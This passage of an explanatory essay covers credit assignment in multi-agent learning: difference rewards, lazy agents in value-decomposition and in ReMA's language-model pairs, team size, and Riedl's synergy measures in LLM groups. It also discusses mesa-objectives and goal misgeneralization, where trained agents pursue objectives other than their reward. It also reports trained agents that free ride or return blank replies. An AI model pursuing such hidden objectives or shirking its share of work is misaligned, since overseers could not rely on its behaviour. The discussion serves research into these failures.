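Here G is the team's objective, z is the joint action, z₋ᵢ is the actions of everyone except member i, and cᵢ is a fixed default action for member i, such as doing nothing. In the warehouse, the other 99 contributions cancel out, so the difference reward is 1 if the robot completed its order and 0 if it did not. With this reward, the robot needs 50 tries of each route however large the team is.

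Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, look for rewards with two properties.

- Alignment with the team objective. Hold the other members' actions fixed and rank one member's possible actions, once by its own reward and once by the team objective. If the two rankings always agree for every member, they call the system "factored".
- Sensitivity to the member's own action, which they call "learnability". It is roughly the difference that the member's choice makes to its expected reward, divided by how much the reward varies for other reasons.

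A common reward is perfectly aligned, because the two rankings use the same numbers. A difference reward is also aligned, because the term it subtracts does not depend on what member i did. Any change by member i that raises its own reward therefore raises the team's result by the same amount. The two rewards differ in sensitivity. In the team of 100, the choice of route changes either reward by 0.2. The noise is about 5 for the common reward and about 0.5 for the difference reward, so the ratio of change to noise is 0.04 for the first and 0.4 for the second.

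Tumer and Wolpert call this reward the "wonderful life utility". *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* explains it as the change in the team's result if the member "had never existed". Tumer and Wolpert also define a version that subtracts the average result over the member's possible actions instead of the result for one default action. The baseline that reduced noise for gradient learners in the A/B game works in much the same way.

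In their test problem, each agent controls one faulty measuring device and decides whether to include it. The team has to choose a subset whose errors cancel out as nearly as possible. With 100 agents and only 200 time steps, the version with the average did best, a simple search that kept any random improvement came second, and agents that learned from the common reward did worst. The advantage of the version with the average over the simple search grew with the number of devices, up to a factor of twenty for 1,000 devices.

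Better credit still does not help a pair stuck at A-A. Suppose the default action is A. If member 2 chooses A, member 1 gets a difference reward of 0 for A and −5 for B. If member 2 chooses B, member 1 gets 0 for A and 10 for B. B is therefore better for member 1 only if member 2 chooses B more than a third of the time, as under the common reward. Because the two rewards are aligned, each member ranks its own actions the same way under both, so the equilibria are also the same. Tumer and Wolpert aim for a point at which no single member can improve the result, and A-A is such a point.

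Difference rewards can also be impractical, because someone has to work out what would have happened without a member's action. But they show that members can have aligned interests without receiving the same reward. A common reward is one way to align a team, but it gives the members of a large team little to learn from.

### Lazy agents

In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017), Sunehag, Lever and colleagues use the term "lazy agent" for a member that stops contributing while its partner does the work. Their example is a soccer team of two with goals as the common reward. If the better player scores with 40% of its shots and the weaker one with 10%, each shot the weaker player takes in the other's place lowers the team's expected score by 0.3 goals. Training therefore discourages the weaker player from shooting, and it never gets the practice that might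 have made it just as good.

Sunehag and colleagues found the weaker player's behaviour in centralized training, where a single learner chooses the actions of both players. The behaviour was a poor local optimum rather than free riding, since there was no second learner to free ride. A single learner with a factored policy can get stuck at A-A in much the same way.

Independent learners had a different problem in their account. Each sees only part of the environment, so it may receive a reward for something that its partner did out of sight and connect it with whatever it was doing itself. Sunehag and colleagues address both problems by writing the team's value as a sum:

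Q(h¹, …, hᵈ, a¹, …, aᵈ) ≈ Σ Q̃ᵢ(hⁱ, aⁱ)

Each term in the sum depends only on one member's own observations hⁱ and action aⁱ. During training, the algorithm compares the sum with the team reward and passes the error back to all the terms. After training, each member chooses the action that maximizes its own term. A central controller maximizing the sum would choose the same actions. Sunehag and colleagues report that this worked much better than central or independent learning in a range of two-player mazes, particularly when combined with shared weights, role information and communication between the networks.

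When the team's value is learned as a sum of one term per member, a member's term does not have to be the value of any particular reward. Each member therefore acts on whatever share of the team's value training happened to assign to it, which is neither the team reward nor an individual reward that someone designed. A sum also cannot represent every team's value. In the A/B game, any sum of two terms makes the values of A-A and B-B add up to the same total as those of A-B and B-A, but the true totals are 15 and 0.

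### A lazy partner with the same weights

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a lazy agent in ReMA, a framework that trains two language-model agents to solve mathematical problems together. A meta-thinking agent plans and checks progress, taking turns with a reasoning agent that carries out the steps. Both use the same weights and differ only in their instructions, and the training algorithm gives every turn equal credit for the final result. After training, the reasoning agent often returned a blank or repeated what its partner had said.

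To measure laziness, Zhang and colleagues hid one agent's message from the model by suppressing all attention to it, then checked how much the predictions for the next message changed. A small change meant the message had little influence. They compared three settings and also counted how many problems each pair of agents solved on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems.

| Setting | Influence of the reasoning agent | Problems solved |
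|---|---|---|
| Before training | substantial | 75.0% |
| After ReMA training | far below that of its partner | 74.4% |
| After ReMA training, with instructions against trivial replies | closer to its partner's, but still weaker than before training | 75.6% |

The scores differ by only three to six problems out of 500, which could easily be chance. The change in influence during training is better evidence. The reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while its partner's grew. The trained pair also did worse on average over seven sets of problems than a single agent trained in the usual way, scoring 52.0% against 55.1% with the smaller of the two models in the main comparison.

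Zhang and colleagues trace the problem mainly to the update formula rather than the shared reward. The formula divides each turn's contribution by the number of turns, so that long conversations do not count for more. If a two-turn conversation and a four-turn conversation both reach the correct answer, each turn has a weight of 1/2 in the short one and 1/4 in the long one, so training strengthens the choices that led to the short conversation more. Blank or trivial replies tend to end conversations early, so training favours them.

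Zhang and colleagues say that the short conversation also has the advantage when both answers are wrong, but their formula appears to imply the opposite, because a larger weight also increases the penalty for a wrong answer. Any preference for short conversations should therefore come from correct answers.

Removing the division only partly solved the problem. Zhang and colleagues also added a reward for messages with more influence, and another for discarding earlier work when this made a correct answer more likely. With all three changes, the smaller model reached 58.4%, better than the single agent.

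ReMA's training favoured shorter conversations, although conversations with the same result received the same reward whatever their length. One agent also came to do most of the work, even though both had the same weights.

Zhang's 2026 survey of language-model teams lists free riding as a recurring failure under shared rewards, because an agent that contributes almost nothing gets the same credit as the others. It also lists laziness as a risk of individual rewards. Zhang gives the example of a critic whose single message about a flaw in the plan turns a 1,500-step run from failure into success. Under a shared reward, that message gets the same credit as routine chatter. Of the 84 works in the survey's hand-picked collection, only one explicitly estimates what would have happened without a particular message.

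### When larger teams learn less

A shared reward can also help members learn the value of an action that earns nothing immediately. Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* with an example involving two places. Visiting the first switches on a signal but earns nothing, and visiting the second earns a reward if the signal is on. An agent alone gets 0 at the first place and has to discover that the visit leads to a reward later. With a shared reward, it can receive something there immediately, because a teammate may be collecting at the second place at the same time. This is more likely in larger teams.

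Their team reward is the average of the members' individual rewards. They prove that as a team grows, this average settles near a fixed value whatever any one member does, so the members eventually get too little information to learn from. This is partly because the reward is an average, since a sum of independent rewards would vary more in a larger team. But with either a sum or an average, each member accounts for a smaller share of the variation as the team grows, as in the warehouse.

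Radke and colleagues therefore expect a team of intermediate size to learn best, and they tested this in several environments:

- In a version of the two-place game with two useless places added, a single agent earned 25.2% of the best possible reward and a team of two earned 66.5%. Further members brought diminishing returns, and the agents' estimates for different actions became more alike.
- In Cleanup, where someone has to clean a river before apples grow, teams of two and four did best. In the team of four, two members cleaned different parts of the river and two picked apples. In a team of six, three members cleaned, but two of them mostly worked on the same stretch.
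- In Neural MMO, a larger game in which agents need both food and water, a single agent learned nothing useful. Teams of two to four did best.

Part of the decline in Cleanup may be unrelated to credit. The map stays the same size, so a larger team shares a limited supply of apples, and the average per member would probably fall even if everyone cooperated perfectly. The duplicated cleaning and the more random choice of actions by members of larger teams are stronger evidence of a credit problem than the decline is.

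*Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2022) divided six agents playing the game Cleanup into teams. Two teams of three and three teams of two both earned more than one team of six with a common reward, and more than six agents with individual rewards. So the agents did not learn to cooperate best when their interests were fully aligned. This counts against treating poor results as a sign of hidden conflict, since the team of six had the least conflict.

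### How training can produce another objective

A member's implicit objective is what it pursues in practice, which may not match the reward. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Evan Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard account of how the two can differ. It distinguishes the base objective, which a training algorithm uses to select a system, from the mesa-objective, which the trained system uses if it searches among possible actions. The algorithm keeps systems that score well on the base objective during training, so if several mesa-objectives lead to equally good training scores, the scores don't determine which one the system ends up with.

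Alex Turner's *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) focuses more on how rewards change a learner. In policy gradient learning, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, but the learner need not represent the reward or want more of it. In the A/B game, for example, a gradient learner stores only a probability for each action. A value learner stores estimates of reward, so "earn a high reward" more naturally describes what it pursues, at least while it continues to learn.

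Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated such a mismatch in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on a video game called CoinRun, where the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end. It could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies, so a loss of skill does not explain why it missed the coin. ReMA's tendency toward short conversations in 2025 is a less clear case. It came from a bias in the update formula, and an agent can develop a habit of giving blank replies without seeking the shortest conversation.

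Agents that share a reward can seem to have a different objective when they have only failed to learn how their own actions affect that reward. In another experiment by Radke and colleagues, 30 agents in five teams of six played the prisoner's dilemma with random partners and shared their rewards within each team. An agent that cooperated lowered its own payoff by 1 and raised its partner's. When the partner gained 2, agents cooperated with teammates but not with others. When the partner gained 5, they learned to cooperate with members of other teams too, although defecting in such an encounter would have earned their own team 1 more. These agents might have acquired a general objective of cooperating, or learned that other teams would cooperate in return. But they may also have failed to detect the loss, because it was divided among six teammates and combined with the results of five other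 games.

### Holding the goal line or winning

In a team of two soccer robots, for example, the striker and the goalkeeper might both receive 1 for a win, 0.1 for a draw and 0 for a loss. The goalkeeper always trains with a good striker. The team wins 70% of its matches if the goalkeeper stays on the goal line and 50% if it joins the attack, so the goalkeeper learns to stay.

Although the reward mainly measures winning, the goalkeeper may have learned a habit of standing still. It may instead have the objective "hold this position" and do whatever is needed to return there, or it may pursue "win" and stay on the line because this usually leads to a win. All three produce the same matches in training and therefore the same rewards. Better credit assignment would not distinguish them, because even a perfect estimate of the goalkeeper's contribution would favor staying on the line.

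Suppose an engineer freezes both policies and replaces the striker with a weak one. The team now wins 20% of its matches if the goalkeeper stays and 35% if it joins the attack. The engineer can also change the payoffs, for instance by counting a draw as a loss when the score is 0-0 with one minute left. A third useful test is to push the goalkeeper off its line.

| Test | Habit of standing still | "Hold this position" | "Win" |
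|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer pushes the goalkeeper off the line | stays where it is | returns to the line | returns to the line |
| A weak striker replaces the good one | stays | stays | joins the attack |
| A draw counts as a loss, one minute left at 0-0 | stays | stays | joins the attack, if this improves the chance of scoring enough |

These tests work only if the goalkeeper can observe the change, for example by seeing the weak striker play or reading the new rule, and knows what joining the attack would achieve. A goalkeeper that has hardly ever left its line may want to win and still stay in goal because it has never learned how to attack. If the goalkeeper is a language model, the engineer could ask it to predict the result of each choice. If it correctly predicts that attacking is better and still stays in goal, ignorance is no longer a good explanation.

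Repeating the tests with training switched on would not reveal what the goalkeeper pursued before training changed it. After enough matches with a weak striker, the algorithm would probably turn a goalkeeper that holds its position into one that sometimes attacks. This would show that the training process responds to the reward, as the causal test with training included already found, but not that the goalkeeper wanted to win all along.

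When competition within a group is repressed, members agree on how to act but, as Gardner and Grafen remark, "may differ in their ultimate objectives". Similarly, a goalkeeper that wants to hold its position and a striker that wants to shoot agree on how to play while conditions match those in training. They may stop agreeing when one of them gets a new partner.

The comparison is limited because training can change a member's objective, whereas in Gardner and Grafen's model an individual's ultimate objective remains its inclusive fitness even when fitness is equalized within the group. If the designer alternates between good and weak strikers from the start of training, a goalkeeper that adapts earns more reward than one that always holds its position, and the algorithm can favour adapting. But the goalkeeper might still learn a rule such as "attack if the striker is slow", which serves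 the team only as long as slow strikers are weak.

The goalkeeper's narrow objective is not by itself evidence against the team having the goal. A muscle cell does not pursue the animal's survival either, but the nervous system redirects the cell when circumstances change. Once training has stopped, nothing in the robot team redirects the goalkeeper. With a weak striker, the team keeps losing matches it could win, so "win" does not describe the goal of either the goalkeeper or the pair.

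### Groups with only group-level feedback

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, asks whether agents that receive feedback only on the group's performance can become more than a collection of individuals. Ten agents each guess a whole number, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate or see one another's guesses, and they do not know the size of the group. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

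A group does badly at this task when its members all behave the same way. Suppose the target is 275 and all ten agents guess 25, for a total of 250. If each responds to "too low" by adding 5, the total is 300. If each then subtracts 5, the total returns to 250, and if they continue this way they never reach 275. The group would reach 275 if five agents added 5 and the other five kept their guesses, but no agent can tell which five it is in.

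Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions, mainly with the language model GPT-4.1:

- Plain: the agents received only the rules.
- Persona: each agent also received an identity, with a name, an occupation, personality traits and values.
- Persona and others: the agents also received an instruction to think about what other agents might do and how their own actions might affect the result.

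Nobody trained the agents on this task, so the experiment concerns shared feedback, not learning from a common reward.

The measures use mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Synergy is information that several quantities provide only together. If both members of an A/B pair choose at random, for instance, one member's choice reveals nothing about whether the pair gets paid, but both choices together determine it. One of Riedl's tests for synergy in the whole group is

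S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

where V is the group's error, Xₖ is how far agent k's guess lies from an equal share of the target, and I is mutual information. The result is positive if the group's current error predicts its next error better than all the agents' separate guesses added together. Ten agents that move up and down in step get a very low score. The group's error then alternates perfectly, which gives 1 bit of information, but each agent's guess also predicts it perfectly, so S = 1 − 10 = −9 bits.

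Another test looks for synergy between pairs of agents. A third measures how well three agents together predict the group's next error, and whether they predict it better than the best pair among them. A statistical model also tests whether agents differ consistently in how much they guess or how they change their guesses.

Riedl found signs of synergy in all three conditions, but the evidence depends on pooling many groups. In the whole-group test, only about 3.5% of groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. The combined p-value was still below 10⁻¹⁶, which is possible if many groups had fairly low p-values just above 0.05. A separate test of the typical group's score, corrected for the upward bias of small samples, was also positive in every condition. The evidence was strongest in the plain condition and weakest with the instruction to think about others (p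 = 0.02).

The other measures differed more clearly between conditions. The guesses of three agents reliably predicted the group's next error only in groups instructed to think about others. But three agents predicted it no better than the best pair, so this coordination came from agents aligning in pairs, not from a more complex pattern. Agents differed more consistently from one another when they had personas, and most of all when they also had the instruction.

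Riedl concludes that the instruction turned a collection of individuals into an integrated, goal-directed group. The groups' results give this only modest support, because success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy (overlapping information) on its own predicted success, though groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014). The evidence that the instruction raised success by increasing synergy narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053).

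Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 succeeded about as often as GPT-4.1, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to escape the back-and-forth. Some Qwen3 agents reasoned in endless loops as they tried to reconcile their own search strategy with feedback that also depended on the other agents.

Riedl cautions that synergy describes how the parts of a group relate to the whole and does not imply sophisticated cognition. The measures also cannot establish what any one agent pursues. An agent with the persona of a cautious accountant may guess low because it expects others to guess high, or because low guesses suit the persona. Replacing its partners with agents that also guess low would help distinguish these explanations. After repeated feedback that the total is too low, an agent that wants the group to hit the target should eventually guess well above its usual level, while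 one only acting out its persona should keep guessing low.
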